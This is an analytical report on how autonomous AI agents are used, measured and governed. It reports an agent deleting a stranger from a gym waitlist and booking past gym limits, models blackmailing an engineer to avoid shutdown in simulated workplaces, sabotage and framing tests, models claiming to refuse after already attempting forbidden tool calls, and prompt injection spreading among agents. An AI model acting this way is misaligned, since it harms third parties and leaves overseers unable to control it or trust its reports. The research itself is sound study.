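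METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon is defined as the task length at which a model still fails half the time.

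The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks, which is often estimated from a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

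Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. METR's method assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian dropped that assumption, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

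What a system can do also depends on the kind of task. METR (2026) describes its original suite as covering skills for research and software engineering, where a program can often check the answer. Its update adds tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on these. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Much of the work of a benefits office or a court is more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

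Records of real work also give lower figures than the benchmark. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that its agents complete, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

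Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that for tasks agents complete 80% of the time, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may arise because the two sets of tasks differ. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on other tests, and a company's researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore, and an institution deciding how much to entrust to an agent should give more weight to results from work like its own.

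The same companies' reports indicate that agents have little role autonomy so far. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that agents rarely did high-level planning, and that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Agents could be planning so rarely because they can't do it or because researchers choose not to hand it over, and usage figures alone don't show which.

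### How much independence agents exercise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) directly examines how agents are used. It draws on records from late 2025 and early 2026 from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, through which other companies' software calls its models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but in the API data they could examine only individual tool calls, which they couldn't join into sessions. For privacy reasons, a Claude model classified the records and the researchers did not read them.

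Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, meaning how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent or given it more ambitious tasks. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

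Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. Sessions by its own staff provide some support: from August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users. The company also contrasts the 99.9th percentile turn, which it puts at about 42 minutes for this purpose, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It warns that the two can't be compared directly, because the turn length is elapsed time and METR's estimate measures task difficulty. The evidence makes it plausible that models have unused capability, at least in programming, but doesn't establish that using it would be safe.

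People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any action in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%.

People who approve everything automatically also interrupt more, because interrupting is their only way to stop a mistake while the agent is working. When the agent asks before every action, the user can stop a mistake by refusing the request, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if experienced users caught no more errors than before.

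Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from approving actions to active monitoring. That is probably part of the explanation, but the company also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that new users start with approval switched on by default. Not all interruptions are corrections. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the roughly 91% of turns without an interruption, the data don't show whether the user watched and was satisfied or wasn't watching.

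Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. Whether it stopped at the right moments is unknown.

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, the company found that a person appeared to be in the loop for 73%. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures need careful interpretation, even though they sound reassuring.

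**The 73% estimate of human involvement is probably too high.** When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always right that no person was involved but sometimes detected involvement where there was none. If 73% is an upper limit, at least 270,000 calls in the sample had no visible human involvement, though some of those may have had a later reviewer whom Anthropic couldn't observe. Involvement was also lower on highly complex tasks (67% of calls), where one might most want it, than on the simplest (87%).

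**The irreversible share is measured per call, but people care about tasks.** About 8,000 calls, or one in 125, were irreversible. If every agent made 124 harmless searches and then sent one email that couldn't be recalled, the figure would still be 0.8%, even though every task ended with an irreversible action. The sample also contains many long programming jobs with repeated file edits, which lowers the percentage further. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, so the study provides little evidence about agents that deal with public offices.

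### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against developing "fully autonomous" systems, meaning those that can write and run code beyond constraints that people have set in advance. They arrange systems on five levels according to who controls the program, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to a system that writes and runs new code.

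1. Each step up the scale transfers control from people to the system.
2. Language models make mistakes and behave inconsistently. When a system takes more steps with fewer checks, its mistakes compound.
3. An agent with access to more accounts can do more damage, whether through its own error or because an attacker has hijacked it.
4. At the lower levels, developers control the code an agent can run, and can block a dangerous route. An agent that writes its own code may open routes that they did not foresee, and may override human control.
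5. Agents that leave people some control already provide much of the benefit.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, since the first three also apply to agents that nobody proposes to ban. Coding agents write and run code every day, and the paper's table of levels, read literally, would count them as fully autonomous even if a person approved each command. The words "beyond constraints" exclude them, as long as the constraints hold. The position then amounts to opposing agents that can escape their limits, which few people would defend building.

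Mitchell and colleagues judged that risk rises with autonomy after reviewing research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. Anthropic's study suggests that the type of action matters at least as much. Claude scored groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 on risk and autonomy. Automated monitoring of computer systems got 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records got 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are rough and don't contradict the narrower claim, which seems right, that the same agent with the same tools becomes riskier as supervision decreases.

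Mitchell and colleagues also point to 1980, when American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The episode is a good reason to keep people in charge of irreversible decisions. But those people needed a second source of information to discover the error, and someone who approves an agent's request based on the agent's own summary doesn't have one.

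The researchers disagree less than the title suggests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also reject full autonomy as a goal, except for systems that have contained effects and limited capabilities and are robustly aligned with what people want. Feng and colleagues think L5 agents may be justified in closed environments, or where the material is so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues worry less about missing approval steps than about training, which could produce very capable systems that pursue goals nobody intended, including their own preservation. They propose instead a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain each answer is. Such a system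 could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, so that other software could block the action.

One difficulty with the proposal is that very little extra software is needed to turn an answer into an action. Anyone could ask the system which step would most advance a goal, have a scaffold carry it out, and ask again. The proposal therefore needs control over how people deploy the system, as well as a different way of training it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* offers a compromise that would keep some of the benefits of agents. It would limit how much agency a system may have, with separate limits for different fields, and have insurers charge more for systems with more agency.

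The essayist Gwern Branwen had anticipated the main objection to all such limits in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A "tool" in this debate is a system that only informs or advises. Branwen argues that a person who has to read and carry out each piece of advice slows the system down, so a competitor who removes that person gains an advantage. Branwen also argues that a system will learn and reason better if it can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or where to use its computing time. Agents would then outperform tools even at answering questions, so anyone who wanted the best answers would have a reason to build agents.

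Events since then fit the prediction fairly well. Developers added web search and then other tools to chat products, partly because the answers improved, and Claude Code's users stopped approving each step as they gained experience. But Branwen's argument depends on incentives, which can change. A law that requires a named person to sign a decision removes the advantage of leaving that person out, at least for those who obey it. The economic half of the argument also holds only if the time saved is worth more than avoiding the errors a person would have caught.

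Asking for approval is worthwhile when e × d × L is greater than c, where e is the chance that an action is wrong, d is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, L is the loss from a wrong action and c is the cost of a review. If a review costs 50p of someone's time, one action in a hundred is wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, asking for approval is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than £100. A mistake in filing the tenant's appeal would probably cost more than that, but a mistake in searching her mailbox wouldn't.

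The best argument against requiring approval for every action is that users may stop paying attention to what they approve, which Feng and colleagues call "rubber stamping". If a tenant's agent sends her forty requests and thirty-nine are for searches, she is less likely to read the one that matters. Anthropic argues that such a rule would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and its evidence comes mainly from programming, where people can test code before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

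Requiring approval only for consequential actions avoids flooding people with requests, but someone has to decide which actions qualify. If the agent decides, it also determines when a person supervises it. A fixed list that covers payments, official filings and messages to outsiders is cruder but harder for an agent to get around, though it will miss whatever its writers didn't think of.

The calculation also depends on whose losses L includes. The tenant compares her own time with her own risk. If her agent files a baseless appeal, council staff have to answer it and other claimants wait longer, but she has little reason to count either loss when she decides whether to switch approval on.

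## The software, social and institutional environments in which agents act

An agent's environment is everything it can observe and change, including people and other agents. The environment often affects the outcome more than the model does. For example, if the tenant's agent filed a baseless appeal in a practice copy of the council's website, nobody would lose anything.

### Four properties of an environment

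Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments by whether changes in them persist, whether someone can reverse those changes, and what an action there means for others. An account of public institutions must also consider whether an act requires authority to be valid, a property the preprint mentions only in a footnote on the law of agency.

Lasting changes are often hard to reverse, but persistence and reversibility are separate properties. An agent that saves a draft makes a lasting change that its user can easily delete. An agent that emails someone's medical history to the wrong address may leave the original file unchanged, yet nobody can make the recipient forget what was in it. Reversibility also depends on who is trying to undo the action, since a clerk may be able to restore a record when the agent that deleted it cannot.

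Authority is the power that rules give someone to make an act valid. For example, a court judgment is binding only if a judge issues it, even though anyone can type one out. If an agent acts without authority, the institution may reject the act, which wastes some time. Or the institution's software may accept it, and someone can then lose out because of a step that nobody was entitled to take.

| Where the agent acts | Does the change last? | Who can undo it? | Who else has something at stake? | What authority does the act need? |
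|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated game of Go | Until the game restarts | Anyone who can restart it | Nobody | None |
| Private copy of a program | Yes | The programmer, from an earlier version | Nobody until its release | The owner's permission |
| Email to colleagues | Yes | Nobody, once they have read it | Everyone it mentions | The sender's permission |
| Waiting list for a class | Yes | Staff, if they notice in time | Everyone else in the queue | A right over the place in question |
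| Form filed with a court | Yes, in an official record | The court, under its own procedure | The other party and the court | The right to act for oneself or for the person named |

### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale distinguishes simulated, mediated and physical environments. A simulated environment can often be reset, whereas changes to a physical one may be permanent. Mediated environments fall in between because people have to act on the agent's output before it has any outside effect.

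The scale also accounts for how much an agent can change. A minor impact is local and temporary, an intermediate one is substantial and lasting, and a comprehensive one approaches full control. The matrix combines impact with the scale's other factor.

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Minor | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
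| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

AlphaGo is at E.1 because, although it has mastered Go, it can affect only the result of a game and cannot change the rules. A Waymo car is at E.4 because it moves through real traffic, where its actions affect passengers and other drivers and are difficult or impossible to reverse. The car does only one kind of work, so its high level comes from its environment rather than its breadth of ability.

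The preprint describes the impact levels in words but suggests measuring them with "empowerment", a quantity from information theory for an agent's capacity to influence what it will sense later. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores close to 0 correspond to agents that only observe, scores up to 0.33 to minor impact, scores from there to 0.67 to intermediate impact, and higher scores to comprehensive impact. The measure suits a robot in a room, which can sense most of what it changes, but it suits paperwork poorly. An agent that submits a form receives the same confirmation message whether the form is harmless or causes someone to lose her home, so a measure based on the agent's later inputs would miss most of the difference.

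### A form filed with a court

Some official acts, like the tenant's benefits appeal, fit none of the three environments. Widening the categories to include them is hard, as a court filing shows. Suppose the landlord sues the tenant for unpaid rent, and the tenant's agent submits a defence through the court's website. The court's software records the filing and marks the deadline as met.

The environment isn't simulated, because neither the agent nor its developer can reset the court's records. It isn't mediated at first either, because the tenant has met her deadline before any judge or clerk looks at the defence, although a judge will eventually read it. The remaining category, "physical", fits only if a changed database entry counts as a physical effect. But a web search also leaves an entry in a server's log, so by that standard nearly everything an agent does online would be physical,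 and the column would no longer distinguish a car from a search engine.

The preprint's own examples raise the same difficulty. To explain why efficacy matters, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The first works in a mediated environment, but the second does not clearly fit any column because it needs no intermediary and moves no object. They acknowledge this gap without filling it when they describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools as acting mainly in a mediated environment but able to shape the world "more directly" through requests to other software.

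*Nature* published a version of the paper in August 2026. According to a detailed Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), this version keeps the three types of environment and the same four example systems. The summary mentions no category for acts that take effect through law or official records, so there is no sign that the revision covers the court form. The summary lists measuring efficacy by empowerment among the unsolved problems.

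The choice of column has little effect on the score. A filing with a minor impact gets E.2 as a mediated act and E.3 as a physical one. The choice matters more for safeguards. An emergency stop is useful for a car, but stopping the tenant's agent a minute after it has filed achieves nothing. The court needs to know whom the agent represents and whether that person agreed to the filing, and it needs a procedure for correcting mistakes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that later versions of the matrix could add speed, scale and thresholds for reversibility. These would help, but none of them covers authority. A fourth column for institutional environments would, although it couldn't be placed clearly to the left or right of "physical", because official forms range from library card requests to applications to evict a family.

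### Other people, and rules about who may act

A social environment contains people or other agents who have their own aims and respond to what the agent does. For example, an agent that moves a meeting on a shared work calendar changes one entry, but six colleagues may then have to rearrange their day. Most expectations in such a setting are unwritten, so the agent may not have been told that moving the same meeting three times is rude.

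An institutional environment also has the kind of rules that make a sheet of paper count as a ballot or an appeal. A "yes" that would only be a reply in a group chat is a vote when a councillor says it in a roll call, and may complete a contract when a buyer says it in response to a written offer. Benefits offices, stock exchanges and parliaments are all institutional environments in this sense, as is a gym with a booking policy, on a smaller scale.

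The software, social and institutional environments in which agents act overlap. A waiting list, for example, is a set of database entries, a queue of people who each want the next place, and a rule about who gets it. An agent with access to the database may be able to change the entries without regard to the people or the rule. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier surveys of agentic AI concentrate on architecture and applications and rarely consider how such systems fit into institutional settings. That may be one reason why schemes such as the efficacy matrix have no category for a court.

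### The gym waiting list

A small incident in Australia shows how the software, social and institutional environments can diverge. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* credits the original report to Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of the Australian broadcaster ABC, which published it on 10 August 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Gym members* page dates the events to 30 April and identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

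A man named Andrew asked his AI assistant to book a popular gym class. The assistant found a way to reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allows. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed a stranger from the list, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Andrew told it to put the other person back. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes its reply: "Bad news – I can't add them back".

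The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security and intelligence agency, responded with a public notice that treats the case as specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended (ASD, 2026). The request was to improve Andrew's position, and removing someone ahead of him does improve it. A person at the front desk would have understood that he wanted an earlier place only if one came free.

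All of these accounts go back to one news report about one user, so the agency's notice is not independent confirmation. Andrew also works for a company that sells AI products. The episode is still useful because so little was at stake. The agent had no unusual power and its user had no bad intentions, yet the change lasted, the agent couldn't undo it, and the loss fell on someone who had never dealt with the agent or its owner.

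ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may involve other users. That step would probably have prevented the removal here, since Andrew tried to reverse it once he knew. But his approval would not have made the removal legitimate. A principal can only give an agent permission to do what the principal is entitled to do, and Andrew had no right to give away a stranger's place. An approval step protects third parties only as far as the person who approves cares about them. The gym's own rules, enforced by its software or staff, would have to provide any further protection.

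### What research on multi-agent systems adds

Computer scientists have studied how software agents should interact for more than thirty years. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue that much of this work is missing from agents built on language models. They compare ten concepts from the older field with current practice and mark norms, institutions and roles as "not modeled". They also describe negotiation and ways of tracking other agents' reputations as absent, and communication between agents as improvised in ordinary language.

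Older agent designs represented an agent's beliefs and aims explicitly. In the belief–desire–intention model, for instance, an agent keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it aims to achieve and which of those aims it has committed to. Other software can inspect these records and check whether a planned action serves a current commitment. Designers can make roles explicit too. If only a party or someone appointed by that party may file on its behalf, the program can check that this condition is met before it files anything.

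Two of Dignum and Dignum's examples show what may go wrong without such structure. In the first, an agent has to make an appointment with a particular person who isn't available, so it books a meeting with someone else, which defeats the purpose of the task. In the second, someone who wants to avoid a visitor has his agent ask the host's agent for the visitor's arrival time. He wants an answer only if the host's agent already has the information, but an agent that handles the request as ordinary conversation might contact the visitor and explain who wants to know. Older agent languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL can separate "tell me if you have this on record" from "find this out for me", because each message has a declared type with a fixed meaning.

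Norms can be "not modeled" in an agent even though its language model has learned about them from training text full of etiquette, contracts and procedure. A current model asked whether it may remove a stranger from a waiting list would very probably answer no. But the typical scaffold has no component that represents the agent's role and checks each action against it, so the model may give the right answer in conversation and still take the wrong step twenty tool calls into a task. Dignum and Dignum support their case with invented examples rather than experiments, so their paper explains how such failures can happen but not how often they do.

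As a remedy, they propose starting with a traditional agent, which keeps the goal and checks the results, and letting a language model handle the practical details of each action. They concede that traditional agents have only the knowledge that someone has written into them, which is why developers turned to language models. The combination should work well for rules with definite conditions, such as who may file or by what date. It will work less well for rules that require "reasonable" notice or "good" cause, because in this design the language model would most likely have to interpret those words.

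### Markets and networks of agents

Roles and protocols matter more when the other party is also an agent. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues consider what happens when large numbers of agents trade and negotiate with each other. They classify these economies by whether somebody designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy. A closed test market in which agents trade tokens is impermeable, while a market where agents buy electricity or delivery slots for real households is highly permeable.

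They expect an agent economy to be emergent and highly permeable unless it is deliberately designed. It could co-ordinate people's wants on a previously impossible scale, but it could also spread shocks between markets and widen inequality, because people with more capable agents would get better deals. They suggest, among other things, auctions designed to share resources fairly and systems for establishing an agent's identity and track record. The paper offers a forecast and proposals, not measurements of an existing agent economy.

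The concept of permeability is useful because it makes a simulated environment's separation from the outside world a matter of degree. Agents in a test market can do little harm while the tokens they trade are worthless. Once someone offers to exchange the tokens for money, the same software affects people outside the market, even though its code has not changed.

Mistakes also become harder to reverse when agents respond to one another. Dignum and Dignum point out that if one agent takes an unwanted step, others may act on the result before any person notices. Someone then has to find and undo every later action that depended on the first. If a tenant's agent cancels a removal van by mistake, the van company's agent may resell the slot within seconds, and the new customer will want to keep it.

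On Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in early 2026, AI agents post messages and reply to one another. The posts are weak evidence of what agents do unprompted, because an agent's owner can tell it what to write. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* says that Moltbook and OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents, took attention and concern about agents "to new heights". Each post on Moltbook becomes part of the input of every agent that reads it, and an agent may treat text in its input as an instruction. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in text that agents read, which security researchers call prompt injection. The Index documents vulnerabilities to it in two of the five browser agents it covers. A successful attack could spread through a network of agents that read one another's posts.

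### What developers disclose

The Index is the most systematic public record of which agents are available and what their developers reveal about them. Its compilers began with 95 candidates and selected 30, using products available at the end of 2025. Each had to meet all four tests of agency:

- it could do most tasks independently, while possibly relying on its principal for critical decisions;
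- it could turn a broad instruction into at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance;
- it could choose its tools and make changes on a computer;
- it could handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

A product also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. The last condition excluded tools that only write code, but Claude Code is in the Index because people can also use it for other work.

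The compilers looked for 45 pieces of information on each of the 30 products. Eight of the 45 concern safety, and the compilers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 safety fields.

| Type of agent | Number | Examples | Usual level of autonomy | Safety fields without public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code | L1 to L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
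| Browser | 5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas | L4 to L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, ServiceNow | Often L3 to L5 once in use | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The levels come from Feng and his co-authors and run from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. Developers of chat agents, which usually wait for the user between turns, publish the most about safety. Developers of browser and enterprise agents, which often act with less supervision, publish less. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish more than most companies, make several of the chat products. An empty field doesn't establish that a company neglects safety, because the compilers used public documents and did not test the products, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive corrections when asked.

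For 21 of the 30 agents, the compilers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. Some of those products may do so without documenting it. Enterprise platforms generally leave the decision to disclose to the business that deploys the agent, so the developer may not know what a customer sees.

Olive, the AI assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, talked to customers as though it were human, according to The Star's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026). Woolworths explained that an employee had written some of Olive's responses about birthdays several years earlier to make it seem more personal, and that it had removed them after complaints. People wrote the misleading lines, so a safety test of the underlying model would not have found them.

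Websites often can't tell whether a visitor is a person or an agent. Of the 30 products surveyed, seven publish stable technical details that let a site recognise them, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. At the time of the survey, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site check that a request came from it.

Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant" and may therefore ignore instructions for automated crawlers to stay away. Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet does not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has a point, because a site that can recognise agents can also block those that help customers compare prices. But the comparison with a human assistant favours Amazon on identification, since a shop can ask a human caller whom she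 works for and expect a truthful answer.

### Where agents act now and where they could

The best evidence of actual use is for software work, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study. That sample covers only one company's customers, and the Index doesn't fill this gap because it excludes tools that only write code. The Index does cover how developers market their products. Twelve of the 30 products are advertised for researching and synthesizing information, eleven for routine business processes such as sales and support, and seven for filling in forms, ordering or booking on websites.

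Business surveys give larger numbers but less detail. MIT's Sloan business school and Boston Consulting Group reported in November 2025 that 35% of the companies they surveyed had deployed agents and another 44% planned to adopt them soon, according to MIT News' *What is agentic AI today* (2026). A company would count as having deployed agents whether it uses one to sort support requests or has handed over its purchasing, so the figures are weak evidence of how many consequential acts agents perform.

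Some governments are opening official channels. In *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, Parazzoli and Monge (2026) point to Ukraine's Diia.AI, which carries out government services through a chat interface, and to projects in Abu Dhabi and Estonia. They add that people elsewhere already paste links to government pages into ChatGPT and ask it to work out a procedure or complete it for them.

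An agent that operates a browser can use most websites built for people, so it can potentially deal with almost any public body that has an online form, whether or not that body has decided to admit agents. The number of official forms that agents already submit is unknown. When an agent product presents itself as Chrome, the office receiving the form has no simple way to identify it as an agent's submission and count it.

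## How a model's behaviour differs between answering and acting

An agent such as the one that booked the gym class may do things that the same model would advise against in a chat. Anyone deciding if an agent is safe to use will want to know whether the model's answers predict its actions, because answers are much easier to test. A tester can read a thousand chat replies without giving the model access to anything.

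### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models matching requests, first as ordinary chat and then with tools. The requests came from finance, healthcare, education and law, and the tools could, for example, change a grade or retrieve a patient's record. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it left out a required authorisation. The researchers then counted how many of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools.

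| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call | The same share with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

The third column covers three kinds of standing instructions (neutral, with safety reminders, and encouraging tool use), and the last column covers only those with safety reminders. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but with tools, Qwen's refusals failed to carry over more than twice as often as Llama's. A buyer who compared only their chat refusals would have missed this difference. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

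These models are small or old, and the experiment both gave them tools and named those tools in the requests. To tell how much the tools themselves contributed, it would help to know how often a model refuses a request in chat but helps with a reworded version, also in chat.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP* (not Osmond and Jego's similarly titled paper), tested six stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs. Half of their prompts named the tools and half only described a goal. The wording made no significant difference for five of the six models, so naming the tools is probably not the main explanation.

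Most of the runs involved requests that a model should refuse, usually worded to get around its rules. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided every forbidden tool call in 80% of these runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Replies contained personal data in 11% of Claude's runs and 42% to 57% of the others'. Adding a paragraph of safety reminders helped all six models, but the share of runs without a forbidden call still ranged from 38% to 95%.

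In some runs, the model ended with a refusal although it had already attempted a forbidden call. Even with the reminders, this happened in about one run in twenty (219 in all). When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, it also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of its 266 refusals.

A model that contradicts itself in this way may have decided to refuse only after acting, rather than ignoring its own refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final reply, which came after the tool calls, and 167 of the 219 cases involved a single forbidden call. They consider exploration an unlikely explanation for those cases, but the pattern also fits a model that opened a record, found that it was confidential and declined to pass it on. The refusal would then be sincere, as far as that word applies, but still misleading, because someone who read only the reply would think nothing had happened.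 In a hospital or a benefits office, opening the record may itself be the breach.

Claude's lead over the other models also needs qualifying, because it made no tool call in 74% of the neutral runs and so could not have broken a rule about actions in them. In runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. These rates are low partly because the scoring treated any call to a tool that held sensitive data as forbidden in four of the six fields. The study is therefore stronger evidence that refusals are unreliable than that Claude has better judgement about which records it may open.

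Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the models with software that blocked forbidden calls. Less personal data reached the replies because the software stopped the calls, but the models still attempted them about as often as before.

Gupta and colleagues looked for an explanation in the internal activity of their five models. Earlier research had found a pattern of activity, called the refusal direction, that tends to be stronger when a chat model is about to refuse. In four of the five models this activity was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe calls. When the researchers restored it to its level in chat, between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model. The models then mostly made no tool call, rather than a safer one. Part of what makes a model refuse in chat seems to be less active when it is choosing an action, but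 this explains only part of the difference in behaviour.

### Simulated workplaces and advice about dilemmas

An agent can also do harm that nobody requested. In 2025, Anthropic tested for this by placing models in fictional companies and giving them a goal and access to email. In the best-known scenario, the model finds messages showing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs of one version. Anthropic called such behaviour agentic misalignment and found it in models from several companies.

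The researchers deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, so the test measured what a model does when it must choose between causing harm and failing. When an ethical option existed, the models generally preferred it. Anthropic knew of no real cases of such behaviour at the time.

Newer Claude models hardly ever fail these tests. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored zero or nearly zero, partly because Anthropic had trained them on scenarios resembling the test. Opus 4.5 scored zero without that practice, which is stronger evidence of improvement. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. That training had been enough while people mainly used the models to chat.

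The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The sizes are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Extra training | Size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
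| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million | About zero |

In the last set, the person has the dilemma and the AI has no tools, yet training on it changed what the model did when it had tools and faced a dilemma itself. This training also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit, but training on dilemmas like those in the test did not. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. A Claude model rewrote each reply in the training conversations to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

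Kutasov and colleagues also added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety-training conversations. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the simulated workplaces.

This result is compatible with the studies of refusals, even though here conduct learned in conversation did carry over to action. Gupta and colleagues tested whether existing refusals carry over, while Kutasov and colleagues changed what the model had learned. A model can learn to refuse chat messages that look harmful without learning anything that applies to a choice between tool calls. Practice in explaining why one course of action is better than another seems to apply more widely.

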